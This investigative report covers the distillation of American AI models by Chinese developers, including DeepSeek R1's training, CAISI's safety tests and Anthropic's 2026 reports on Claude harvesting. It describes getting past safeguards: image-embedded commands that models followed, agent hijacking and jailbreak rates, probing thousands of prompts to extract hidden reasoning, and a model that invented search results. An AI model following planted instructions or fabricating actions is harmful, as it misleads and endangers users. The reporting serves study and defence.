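They first tried it on mathematics. The team gathered competition problems with numerical answers, which are easy to check, and had GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, rewrite the existing solutions in longer steps. They trained a mathematical version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 on the rewritten solutions, and then on solutions from o1. OpenAI showed only a summary of o1's reasoning, so the team had to prompt for more detail. According to *Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024), a later paper on reproducing o1, they asked o1-mini, the smaller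 version, to expand its summaries. The Qwen model therefore learned from a reconstruction of the reasoning, which may differ from what o1-mini did.

The student solved 13 of 30 problems from a 2024 American mathematics competition. OpenAI's o1-preview solved 12, and on that basis the team announced that the student had surpassed it. A one-problem difference means very little on a test this short, because a model with a 40 per cent chance on each problem would typically vary by two or three problems from one such test to another. The actual teacher, o1-mini, solved 21. The comparison also leaves out the Qwen model's score before training, so it doesn't show how much of the student's performance came from o1.

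Reuters described a second experiment, on whether mathematical reasoning would help with other subjects. The team took these steps:

1. They selected about 5,000 of the o1 answers, choosing ones in which the model checked or corrected itself.
2. They translated the answers into Chinese with GPT-4o mini and kept both versions, which made 10,750 examples.
3. They trained Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a general chatbot with 72 billion weights, to reproduce the answers.

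This was text-only distillation, and its effects were mixed. Three experts rated answers to 100 general questions, and the average score rose from 81.6 to 88.0 on one half and from 77.2 to 87.2 on the other. But accuracy on one set of Chinese factual questions fell from about 69 to 63 per cent. The trained model's answers also sometimes described search-engine queries it had not run and included made-up results.

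Huang and colleagues also tested safety, which is unusual in papers of this kind. They put 600 questions to the model before and after training and had another model judge the answers. The share of safe answers fell from 94.3 to 93.0 per cent. Most of the change came from one set of 200 questions, on which unsafe answers rose from 16 to 27. Some of that could be chance, but it is what one would expect from training a chatbot on mathematics alone and doing nothing to maintain its refusals. The test compared Qwen only with itself before training, so it does not show whether any of o1's safeguards were transferred.

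The team was uneasy about its own success. They complained that many groups were using distillation without admitting it, though they named none, and warned of a "dependency cycle" in which researchers wait for a stronger foreign model and imitate it. They feared that students would learn to write prompts instead of learning to develop new methods. They also argued that a distilled model can never surpass its teacher. That seems too strong to me as a general rule, because a developer can improve a distilled model further by rewarding it for correct answers to problems that a computer can check.

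To encourage disclosure, Huang and colleagues gave seven attempts to reproduce o1 a score out of 100 for openness about data, methods and results. DeepSeek's early R1-Lite model got 20 and Moonshot's k0Math got 16, and neither got any points for describing its data. The team gave its own project the highest score, 79, but said in a footnote that, because of OpenAI's terms of use, it would not fully disclose how it had distilled o1.

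Companies have published similar work. In April 2025 Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese, then refining and scoring it before training smaller Qwen models. OpenAI's terms restrict using its outputs to develop competing models, and Qwen models compete with OpenAI's. Of the published examples, this looks like the most direct conflict with those terms, unless OpenAI had agreed to it or an exception in the terms applied. In February 2026 researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong and the food-delivery company Meituan described having GPT-4o plan how a group of AI agents should divide programming problems, and using the plans to train a smaller model to organise the agents. Alibaba, Meituan and the university did not answer Reuters' questions.

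### What the government encourages

Chinese authorities promote distillation, but Reuters found no government document that instructs companies to distil American models. Officials want AI cheap enough to run in factories across the country. Central and local governments have also paid for research on "model lightweighting", which means making models small enough for drones, satellites and other devices with little computing power.

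A company can do all of this lawfully with a Chinese teacher model, since DeepSeek and Alibaba both publish open-weight models. The documents are therefore weak evidence that Beijing directs unauthorised copying. But they give companies a reason to produce small, capable models quickly, and some may decide that using an American teacher is the fastest way. When American officials raised the subject at talks in Chengdu in July 2026, their Chinese counterparts defended distillation as a standard technique.

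Cheung cites Han Shuo, a legal scholar at Xiangtan University, who considers the American companies' bans on distillation practically unenforceable and wants Beijing to let Chinese developers distil foreign models for a set fee, even if the owners object. The proposal is not government policy.

Sources disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. An American official told Reuters that the US government considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations said it was one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All three spoke anonymously. Papers cannot settle the question because they show which techniques people tried, but not how much each contributed to a commercial model.

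### Experiments and deployment

Open publication makes it unusually easy to trace where research came from. *Research on automatic extraction of technical and function words*, a civilian study of patents on connected vehicles, names ChatGPT as the teacher and the Chinese model ChatGLM3 as the student.

The papers are dated by the time they appear, though. The delay is usually one to two years, according to Cheung, but a Chinese journal published one 2026 article on testing military AI more than 28 months after receiving it. This helps explain why these studies use teacher models such as GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku, which are far behind today's best. Cheung concludes that the papers show the minimum of what Chinese institutions can do. Secret work will not appear in journals, and researchers now have more reason not to disclose that they used American teacher models.

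But papers can also exaggerate. Researchers want their work to look useful, and many military projects never get beyond a demonstration. In an earlier review of papers, patents and purchasing records, Reuters (2025) could not establish whether all the products described had been built, and noted that a patent does not prove that a technology works. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University, for example, said a system powered by DeepSeek had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a job that would take human planners 48 hours. Reuters could not verify this claim, and even accurate times would not show that the assessments were good.

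Purchasing records are better evidence of use, since an organisation that buys a service probably intends to use it. Reuters found tender documents in which state-linked Chinese bodies sought access to American chips and AI models through cloud services, which did not break American rules at the time. The better-documented military cases involve Chinese models. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, reported that PLA Unit 61716, which handles psychological warfare against Taiwan, had worked with a Chinese company on a system powered by DeepSeek. The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), another American policy group, found documented state use of DeepSeek and Qwen but only indirect ties for Moonshot and MiniMax. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* also includes a diagram of how outputs from American models could end up in state systems, with a caution that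 nobody has traced that path for every model.

The security company Recorded Future (2025) judged it "very likely" that the PLA's intelligence tools use models from Meta and OpenAI as well as Chinese ones. No public record confirms that the PLA uses a system trained on the outputs of American models.

### Testing of the military systems

Very little is publicly known about how the PLA tests these systems. The published results mostly measure how well a model performs its task: ChatBIT's word-overlap scores, the quality of Unit 96941's code summaries, and the jamming program's score in simulation. They don't show how often a system fails in unfamiliar conditions, or whether an operator would notice the failure.

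Chinese military researchers do discuss the problem. Jin and Bao (2026), in *Preliminary exploration of test data analysis technology for intelligent system*, argue that traditional ways of analysing test data work poorly on military AI, and propose using large language models to help. Those models could introduce the same kind of error that the testers are trying to find. Another Chinese paper, *Intelligence Enhancement and Intelligence Limitations for Class ChatGPT-Like Empowered Command and Control*, predicts large gains from giving commanders tools like ChatGPT but warns that the tools' limits could have catastrophic consequences.

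The closest thing to a published safety test is a study from Nanjing University of Science and Technology, which has long-standing military links. The researchers hid written commands in pictures of tanks and warships, then gave the pictures to models that can read images. GPT-4o and two versions of Claude reportedly followed the hidden commands. An enemy could use the same method against a command system that relies on such a model, for example by painting instructions on a vehicle. The study shows that Chinese researchers know about this weakness, but not whether the PLA checks its own systems for it.

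Outside reviewers cannot provide the missing safety oversight. CAISI and UK AISI can download and test Llama or Qwen, but the PLA's altered versions may behave quite differently. China's CAC reviews services offered to the public, not internal military systems. *ChatBIT and the Militarisation of Open-Source AI* (2025), a commentary from RSIS, a Singapore school of international studies, found that international discussions of AI governance had paid little attention to military uses of open models.

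## DeepSeek R1 and the dispute over OpenAI's outputs

DeepSeek, a Hangzhou subsidiary of the hedge fund High-Flyer, released R1 on 20 January 2025. R1 is an open-weight model that reasons at length before answering. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) puts it roughly level with OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and science. DeepSeek charged $2.19 for a million tokens of output, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1-preview. Nvidia's shares fell 17 per cent between 24 and 27 January as investors wondered whether AI developers would need fewer chips than expected.

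By the end of the month, OpenAI was alleging that DeepSeek had trained on answers from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek has since published an unusually detailed account of its methods but has not published its training data, so outsiders have had to judge the allegation on indirect evidence.

### How DeepSeek trained R1, by its own account

DeepSeek built R1-Zero from V3-Base, a model with 671 billion weights that it had trained to predict text. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes giving V3-Base problems with checkable answers, mostly in mathematics, coding and logic, and rewarding it for correct ones. DeepSeek supplied no worked solutions.

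The method, GRPO, compares a model's answers with each other. For each question the model writes 16 answers. In mathematics, a correct one earns a reward r of 1 and a wrong one earns 0. Leaving aside a small extra reward for formatting, each answer then gets a score called its advantage:

A = (r − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If 4 of the 16 answers are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then makes the correct answers more probable and the wrong ones less probable, with limits on how far the model can shift at once. If all 16 are wrong, they all score the same and the model learns nothing from that question. GRPO therefore needs a base model that already gets some answers right, and the dispute is partly about where V3-Base got that ability.

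R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent during training. Its answers grew longer, and words such as "wait" and "check" became much more common. But it was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese with English, so DeepSeek built R1 in four further steps:

1. It trained V3-Base on a few thousand worked examples written in a readable, conversational style.
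2. It repeated the reinforcement learning, with an added reward for keeping to one language.
3. It had the resulting model write solutions, kept about 600,000 correct ones, added about 200,000 examples of writing, translation and other general tasks, and trained V3-Base on the whole set.
4. It ran a last round of reinforcement learning, in which other models also scored answers for helpfulness and harmlessness.

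An outside model's answers could most easily have entered the training data in the first or third step. DeepSeek says that R1-Zero produced the worked examples in the first step, and that human annotators and its V3 chatbot helped rewrite them. DeepSeek also openly used distillation to train six smaller models, built on Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama, on the 800,000 examples from the third step.

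### What OpenAI alleged

In 2024, before R1's release, Microsoft's security researchers noticed that people allegedly connected to DeepSeek were taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API, according to *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026), a Just Security article in favour of sanctions. After R1 came out, OpenAI said that it had worked with Microsoft to identify attempts to distil its models and had closed the accounts involved. OpenAI declined to give details when Fortune (2025) asked for its evidence about DeepSeek. David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models.

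OpenAI was more specific in a memorandum to the House Select Committee on China on 12 February 2026. It accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American laboratories' work and said it had detected "new, obfuscated methods" of getting around its defences, according to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2026). OpenAI also wrote that accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had found ways to reach its models through third-party routers that hid where the requests came from, and that employees had written code to automatically collect outputs for distillation, according to a Reuters report carried by The News. DeepSeek and High-Flyer did not immediately respond to Reuters.

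These passages describe the collection of outputs but not what DeepSeek did with them. A developer may want a rival's outputs for testing as well as training, and DeepSeek openly used GPT-4o to judge answers in its safety tests. Hidden routers and automated collection suggest a purpose beyond testing, but the memorandum, as Bloomberg described it, was mainly about DeepSeek's efforts to train R1's successor, so it adds little about how DeepSeek made R1.

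Some of R1's critics have claimed more than the evidence supports. Yusuf Mahmood, in written testimony to the same committee, said DeepSeek had used a distillation attack to create R1, and added that the company's paper described using "external data" to improve the model. But "external data" could mean almost any data from outside the company, including the programming-contest problems that DeepSeek says it used.

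### DeepSeek's denial

Nature published a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper on 17 September 2025, along with the referees' exchanges with DeepSeek. In those exchanges, DeepSeek's researchers said that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. They acknowledged that V3-Base, like most language models, had been trained on AI-written text from the web.

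*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the version of the R1 paper published in Nature, says in its supplement that the training data for R1's base model, V3-Base, consisted only of ordinary web pages and e-books. It says that some of the pages contained "a significant number of OpenAI-model-generated answers", so the base model might have gained knowledge from other companies' models indirectly. It adds that DeepSeek "did not intentionally include" text generated by OpenAI in the cooldown, the last part of a base model's training.

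Indirect copying of this kind is hard to avoid because people have posted ChatGPT's answers all over the web. It also differs from using false accounts because DeepSeek would not have broken any agreement with OpenAI by downloading a public page. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* records DeepSeek's statement that it also licenses datasets from outside suppliers. A supplier could have used OpenAI's models to write one of these datasets without telling DeepSeek.

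The supplement includes two pieces of evidence that bear on whether DeepSeek used o1's outputs. First, V3-Base's training data ends in July 2024, two months before OpenAI announced o1. If that date is right, the data may include plenty of GPT-4's answers but none of o1's. Second, DeepSeek trained Qwen2-Math-7B, a small Alibaba model also released before o1, by reinforcement learning for about 10,000 steps. The model then solved 22.3 per cent of AIME 2024, compared with 7.9 per cent for Alibaba's own chat version and 9.3 per cent for GPT-4o.

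So reinforcement learning can improve a model's reasoning without o1's outputs. But the model in this experiment scored 22.3 per cent, far below R1's 79.8, and the experiment does not prove that R1's training data contained no o1 outputs.

DeepSeek trained one 32-billion-weight Qwen model by reinforcement learning alone, and it scored 47.0 per cent on AIME. Another, trained on R1's answers, scored 72.6 per cent. Copying from a strong reasoning model clearly works well for a smaller one, which might tempt a developer to do it. DeepSeek would have found it harder to copy from o1 this way because OpenAI did not show that model's full reasoning.

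Outside researchers mostly found the denial credible. Huan Sun of Ohio State University told Scientific American that it was "as convincing as what we could see in any publication". Lewis Tunstall, a Hugging Face engineer who refereed the paper, said he could not be completely sure that DeepSeek had used no OpenAI examples, but that other laboratories' attempts to reproduce R1 suggested its method was good enough without them. Another referee, Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University, said in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* that DeepSeek had "basically showed its hand", but he thought it was too early to draw conclusions about what happens inside the models.

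Tunstall argues that DeepSeek did not need OpenAI's reasoning, but DeepSeek could still have used some. The denial is also fairly narrow. It covers reasoning examples, but R1's general training set reused material from V3's training set, and the Nature supplement does not trace where that material came from.

### The dates in the joint advisory

The US government's accusation is much broader. In their joint advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI say that DeepSeek distilled twelve named American models "to train their R1 and V3 models" between late 2024 and mid-2025. Most of those models did not exist when DeepSeek released R1:

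| American model on the agencies' list | Released | First R1 or V3 version to follow |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | V3, December 2024 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | V3, December 2024 |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | V3-0324, March 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | April 2025 | R1-0528, May 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22 May 2025 | R1-0528, 28 May 2025 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | V3.1, August 2025 |
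| Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 | Early August 2025 | V3.1, 21 August 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | V3.2, December 2025 |

The list also includes "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", which are not names OpenAI used. The agencies probably mean GPT-4.1 mini and nano, from April 2025, although the first could be GPT-4o mini, from July 2024.

The accusation makes more sense if "R1 and V3 models" includes the updates that DeepSeek released under those names, though some of the gaps are still very short. R1-0528 came out six days after Claude Sonnet 4, which is hardly enough time to collect Sonnet 4's answers, train on them and test the result, so V3.1 is more likely to have used them. For GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, the more likely candidates are the versions that followed V3.1 in the autumn. DeepSeek released an experimental V3.2 on the same day that Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5, so only the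 final V3.2, released in December, could have used Sonnet 4.5's answers. December is well outside the agencies' own period, which ends in mid-2025. The agencies may have merged several campaigns into one list or got the period wrong. They do not say which models they think contributed to which version.

For the original R1, that leaves GPT-4, GPT-4o and perhaps GPT-4o mini. R1 could not have learned much mathematics from any of them. By DeepSeek's figures, GPT-4o solved 9.3 per cent of AIME 2024, fewer problems than V3-Base could solve before its reinforcement learning began. The obvious teacher would have been o1, which is not on the list. GPT-4o's answers might well have helped with writing, legal questions or general conversation, which the agencies include among the abilities they say DeepSeek extracted. If that happened, OpenAI would have a real complaint about its terms of use, but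 those answers would not explain why R1 reasons as well as o1.

### Style and mistaken identity

Much of the public suspicion came from how DeepSeek's models write. When V3 came out in December 2024, users found that its responses sometimes identified it as ChatGPT, and many took this as proof that DeepSeek had trained it on OpenAI's outputs.

A language model has no memory of its training, so when a user asks which AI model it is, it produces a likely answer. In text from the web, that answer is often ChatGPT. A model trained on many of OpenAI's answers would misidentify itself as ChatGPT whether its developer harvested those answers through an API or picked them up from public pages.

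The strength of this evidence depends on how often the mistake would happen under each explanation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90 per cent of models trained on harvested answers sometimes call themselves ChatGPT, as do 60 per cent of those trained only on recent web text. Someone who first thought the two explanations equally likely should then raise their estimate of the chance of harvesting from 50 to 60 per cent (0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6)), a small change for such a striking mistake.

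A chatbot's correct answer about who made it proves even less about whether it was copied. Developers usually train a chatbot on examples about its own name and maker, and DeepSeek lists such "self-cognition" data among R1's general training examples. A few of these could stop a copied model from identifying itself as the original.

When two models write in a similar style, one's text probably influenced the other, but the similarity doesn't show how. Chi and colleagues' experiments also suggest that a model can pick up another's style without gaining much of its skill. R1's reasoning style is especially hard to interpret because DeepSeek designed it. R1-Zero tended to write "we" or use no pronoun, and DeepSeek rewrote its examples in the first person singular because users found that more engaging.

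A provider could get stronger evidence by planting a harmless invented fact in its answers to a suspicious account. If OpenAI planted a fact that appeared nowhere else, and a new DeepSeek model later repeated it, coincidence or public web text would be a poor explanation. OpenAI has not published any evidence of this kind about R1.

### What the $5.6 million paid for

Many people repeated the claim that R1 had cost less than $6 million. That figure comes from DeepSeek's estimate of $5.576 million for the final training run of V3, the model R1 was built on. The estimate covers about 2.8 million hours on Nvidia's H800 chips, at an assumed rent of $2 an hour per chip. It leaves out earlier research and trial runs, as Taboga notes. It also excludes salaries and the cost of buying the chips.

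DeepSeek gave the cost of turning V3-Base into R1 only in the Nature version:

| Stage | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Training R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating the supervised examples | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Training R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

The hours DeepSeek reports for the two training runs are consistent with the other details it gives. It used 512 chips for about 198 hours on R1-Zero and about 80 hours on R1. Together with V3, the runs cost about $5.9 million. The Stanford AI Index put the computing cost of GPT-4 at about $79 million and that of Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model at about $170 million. Taboga warns that DeepSeek's figures are mostly self-reported and that later analyses raised doubts about them.

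NSA, CISA and FBI call the $5.6 million figure misleading for a different reason, which is that it omits "the true cost of the data acquired through extensive malicious distillation". This assumes that the accusation is true. Even if it is, the data need not have been expensive. R1's 800,000 supervised examples came to about 4.3 billion tokens. Buying that much output at list price would have cost about $260,000 from o1-preview, or $43,000 from GPT-4o. A real campaign would cost more, because OpenAI charges for the reasoning it hides and a developer would discard many answers. But the developer's largest saving would come from not having to develop the teacher model itself, and the price of the model's answers doesn't reflect what OpenAI spent on that.

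The headline was misleading mainly because people compared one training run with the whole budget of an American laboratory.

### CAISI's tests

On 30 September 2025 CAISI published a comparison of three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* summarises results from 19 benchmarks, some public and some built by CAISI with universities and other agencies. The best American model solved over 20 per cent more of the software and cybersecurity tasks than V3.1, DeepSeek's best. One American model also cost 35 per cent less than V3.1 to reach similar performance, despite DeepSeek's reputation for being cheap.

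DeepSeek's safeguards did even worse. CAISI tested agent hijacking, in which someone slips malicious instructions to an AI agent to divert it from its user's task. Agents running on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times as likely to follow these instructions as agents running on the leading American models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. CAISI also tested jailbreaking, which means wording a request to get past a model's refusals. With one common technique, R1-0528 complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. On political questions, the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models.

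CAISI belongs to a government that wants American AI to win, and the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, used the results to call reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". DeepSeek's own tests of the original R1 agree with CAISI about jailbreaking, though. Its researchers combined 1,120 test questions with a collection of 2,232 jailbreaking instructions and had GPT-4o judge the answers:

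| Model | Unsafe answers to plain questions | Unsafe answers after jailbreaking |
|---|---|---|
| R1 alone | 25.2% | 85.9% |
| R1 with DeepSeek's filter | 8.5% | 4.3% |
| V3 alone | 17.6% | 36.4% |
| GPT-4o | 22.0% | 30.4% |
| o1 | 9.0% | 12.1% |

The figures for OpenAI's models include the effect of any filters OpenAI runs, so they are not directly comparable with those for "R1 alone". DeepSeek's filter searches each conversation for keywords and sends suspicious conversations to V3 for review. It works well against these attacks, but partly because R1 with the filter refused 87 per cent of the jailbreaking questions. DeepSeek advises anyone who builds a service on R1 to add a similar filter.

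The 2025 results are for models that DeepSeek has since replaced. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* found that this open-weight successor, tested in April 2026, was about eight months behind the leading models. Digital Today reported that the comparison used nine benchmarks in five areas and put V4 Pro close to GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. The eight-month gap is a measure of capability, and a model could close it while remaining just as easy to hijack.

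None of these tests links DeepSeek's weak safeguards to copying. CAISI compared finished models from companies that differ in their data, methods and probably in how much effort they put into safety training. The political results are hard to attribute to copying from American models, which repeated far fewer of the narratives.

By DeepSeek's own figures, jailbreaking worked on R1 more than twice as often as on V3, even though the two share the same base model, including any OpenAI text it took from the web. R1's greater vulnerability therefore probably came from its later training. DeepSeek says that training consisted largely of mathematics and code from its own models, and training of that kind can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests even without another company's outputs. If DeepSeek secretly used OpenAI's answers at that stage, they could have contributed too. Separating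 the two explanations would require training two copies of the same model, one with OpenAI's answers and one without, and running the same safety tests on both.

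## The campaigns against Claude reported in 2026

Three times in 2026, Anthropic accused Chinese developers of using false accounts to collect answers from its Claude models for training. Each time it reported the number of "exchanges", each presumably a request to Claude and its answer. Anthropic has given many more figures than OpenAI did when accusing DeepSeek, but these come from Anthropic's own logs, and nobody outside the company has published a check of them.

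### Three disclosures

On 23 February, Anthropic attributed over 16 million exchanges with Claude, made through about 24,000 accounts, to DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. Google's threat researchers also reported attempts that month to extract the reasoning of its Gemini models, including one that used more than 100,000 prompts. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) counts Google among the companies that blamed Chinese firms in February, but Google's researchers referred more broadly to private companies and academics around the world.

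Anthropic made the second accusation in a June letter to US senators, which Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*. It concerned operators "affiliated with Alibaba" and its Qwen laboratory. Anthropic made the third on 10 September, in a long report on misuse of Claude that named seven laboratories.

| Developer | February | June | September |
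|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | 28.8 million (22 April to 5 June) | 151 million (May to July) |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | – | 23 million (May to July) |
| MiniMax | 13 million | – | No count |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | – | 12.1 million (14 days in July) |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | – | – | 3.4 million (17 days in June and July) |
| Xiaomi | – | – | 400,000 (20 days in March and April) |
| SenseTime | – | – | No count |

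Most of these figures are minimums. The two Alibaba periods overlap from 1 May to 5 June, so adding them would count some exchanges twice. If the June count was complete, no more than 28.8 million of the 151 million exchanges happened before 6 June. That leaves at least 122 million for the next eight weeks, or about 2.2 million a day, compared with 640,000 a day in the earlier period. Either the traffic more than tripled or Anthropic missed most of it the first time. The same explanations are possible for DeepSeek, which had 80 times as many exchanges in two weeks of July as Anthropic had reported in February.

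The counts also mix different activities. Anthropic attributes more than 3 million exchanges over ten days in June to Zhipu, but says most of them were for cleaning up answers Zhipu had already collected. Alibaba's staff also used Claude to help build the software that trains their models. Because not every exchange produces a training example, a laboratory with ten times as many exchanges may not have ten times as much training data.

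SCSP combined the February and June figures into a total of at least 44.8 million exchanges and about 49,000 accounts. It acknowledges that the company figures it lists add up to 45.35 million. It calls the figures "provider-reported allegations" and warns that they cover different periods. The total was already far too low when SCSP published it in October, because it left out the September figures.

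### Transfer stations

A Chinese laboratory cannot buy access to Claude directly, so it needs an intermediary, usually a transfer station. The laboratory sends a request to the transfer station, which forwards it to Claude from one of its own accounts and returns the answer. Anthropic sees the transfer station's account but not the laboratory.

Uren describes a supply chain, drawing on Zilan Qian's profile of this market for the newsletter ChinaTalk. Some firms open accounts in bulk, and others supply foreign phone numbers or take payment in China. If a provider demands proof of identity, agents may travel to poorer countries and recruit real people to pass the check. Anthropic adds that the accounts often depend on stolen credit cards and access keys stolen from legitimate customers.

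Transfer stations sell access to AI laboratories, but also to professors, students, programmers and hobbyists, at prices that Uren puts as much as 70 to 90 per cent below the official ones. They can afford this partly because they use up free sign-up credits and split one subscription among several people. They also sell records of their customers' conversations to model developers. SCSP notes that using a transfer station does not prove that a customer is distilling a model.

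All this makes distillation traffic hard to separate from ordinary use. In February Anthropic described one network that ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with unrelated customers' requests. When Anthropic closed an account, another replaced it. According to the September report, Alibaba lost a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts and quickly moved to a second. At the campaign's peak, more than 3,500 accounts sent nearly 3 million requests a day, or roughly 850 each. Programming agents send many requests for one task, so that rate alone does not prove that any one account is copying, but thousands of accounts sending requests at that rate together are hard to explain as ordinary use.

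A laboratory can also buy transcripts instead of querying the model itself. Anthropic says that SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. It says the vendors had got them from applications and routing services that logged their users' conversations.

Anthropic also says that MiniMax used a shell company to set up its own transfer station and collect customers' conversations with American models. One piece of evidence it gives is that the service sells only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, not MiniMax's. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because customers in China can get Chinese models without help, so any reseller there might offer only American ones. The hidden ownership is more suspicious, but Anthropic published nothing that would let an outsider confirm it.

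### Turning transcripts into training data

Raw transcripts make poor training data. A programming session may run to dozens of messages, including failed commands and pieces of the user's own files. Before text-only distillation, a developer has to remove the bad answers and clutter, then arrange the rest as requests followed by good answers.

According to Anthropic, laboratories used Claude for much of this work too. Xiaomi had it shorten long conversations, judge answers and write both sides of simulated conversations between a programmer and a model. Xiaomi also had Claude rebuild the programming environments where the original sessions took place. Such environments are useful for reinforcement learning because a student model can attempt the same task many times while a program checks whether its code works. Zhipu used Claude to write tasks, solutions and tests, and to filter training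 data.

In February Anthropic had accused DeepSeek of having Claude grade answers against written criteria, so that the grades could serve as rewards in reinforcement learning. This leaves even less trace, because the student model learns to write what Claude would grade highly, but its training data need not contain any text Claude wrote. Anthropic also said that DeepSeek had Claude produce "censorship-safe alternatives" to politically sensitive questions, probably to teach its own models to steer conversations away from such topics.

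The allegation against Zhipu most clearly relevant to safety involves hacking. Before releasing its GLM 5.3 model, Zhipu allegedly made practice challenges from public lists of software flaws and tried to have Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most capable generally available model, solve them. Fable's safeguards repeatedly interfered. Zhipu's staff then moved to another American company's best model and used the older Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade its answers. Anthropic says they chose these models "expressly because they assessed the safeguards were weaker". This account flatters Anthropic's own product, but if it is accurate, filters around a model can limit what a distiller gets out of it.

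### Collecting hidden reasoning

The most valuable material was Claude's reasoning. A reasoning trace gives a student model both the answer to a hard problem and the intermediate steps, including mistakes and their corrections. Providers therefore often hide the full trace and show a summary.

Anthropic says that Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Zhipu all built software to collect Claude's traces in bulk. One laboratory, which it does not name, first sent more than 12,000 requests to compare ways of getting past the restrictions. Most failed, and the laboratory then used the successful ones in a larger campaign.

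When a model reconstructs its reasoning afterwards, as o1-mini did for researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong, the result is worth less than the original trace. In September, however, Anthropic said that Moonshot and DeepSeek had recovered reasoning it had meant to keep hidden. That would be a more serious failure of its defences than a model giving an explanation to a customer who asks for one.

Anthropic has since made the hidden text harder to recover and improved its software for detecting extraction attempts. It may also ask customers it finds suspicious to prove their identity. These measures leave less to examine for honest users who want to check Claude's work and for outside safety researchers who study reasoning traces for signs of deception.

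### Users' conversations sent to Claude

The September report made a new kind of accusation, that Moonshot and DeepSeek had passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and shown the customers Claude's answers. According to the report, people who thought they were talking to Moonshot's Kimi were sometimes getting answers from Claude.

In one ten-day period, Moonshot allegedly relayed almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. That averages fewer than six requests per account per day, which would look like normal use. Moonshot saved at least some of the conversations for training. DeepSeek allegedly identified users who reached its models through programming tools, including Anthropic's Claude Code, and relayed requests from some of them.

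Xiaomi, by contrast, saved customers' sessions with its MiMo models and ran them through Claude afterwards. Anthropic found no sign that Xiaomi showed Claude's answers to customers. Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi extended a free trial of MiMo-V2-Pro to gather material, because most of the copying began as the trial was ending. The timing fits, but companies also extend free trials to attract customers.

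The Taiwanese news report *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑* (林, 2026) distinguishes relaying from distillation. A distilled model answers on its own once trained, whereas a relayed service needs Claude when a question is asked. Anthropic could stop the relaying by closing the accounts, but this would not remove what a distilled model had already learned.

The privacy problem is serious if the account is true. The relayed material included names, email addresses and company files from users writing in at least a dozen languages. Many of these users came through routing services popular in the United States and Europe, although Anthropic said in Xiaomi's case that it had no indication of exposed American data. One engineer at a large Chinese state-owned company revealed internal code and working login credentials from several firms. Another user, whom Anthropic thinks was probably connected to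 the PLA, uploaded surveillance-camera records of a single person in Chengdu. DeepSeek relayed requests that contained credentials for a Russian government database.

Some Chinese and Russian official data ended up on the servers of an American company. Anthropic says the practice is likely inconsistent with privacy laws and with the laboratories' own terms. China's Personal Information Protection Law generally requires a company to tell people and obtain their separate consent before sending their personal information abroad.

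Anthropic is less certain about consent than its wording suggests. It writes that Moonshot "silently" forwarded requests and that the state-owned company's engineer had no way of knowing, but it also says in the same account that it does not know whether Moonshot notified its customers. The terms of service might have mentioned outside providers, though few people would take that to mean a rival's model was answering them.

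Anthropic must have examined users' conversations to describe the cases in this detail. Those users never chose to use Claude and probably never saw its privacy policy. A company investigating fraud has good reason to look at the traffic, but the users had no say in this review either.

The story reached Chinese readers. The business news outlet Caixin (财新网) put the alleged leak of Chinese users' data in the headline of its article, *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026).

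### How Anthropic identified the laboratories

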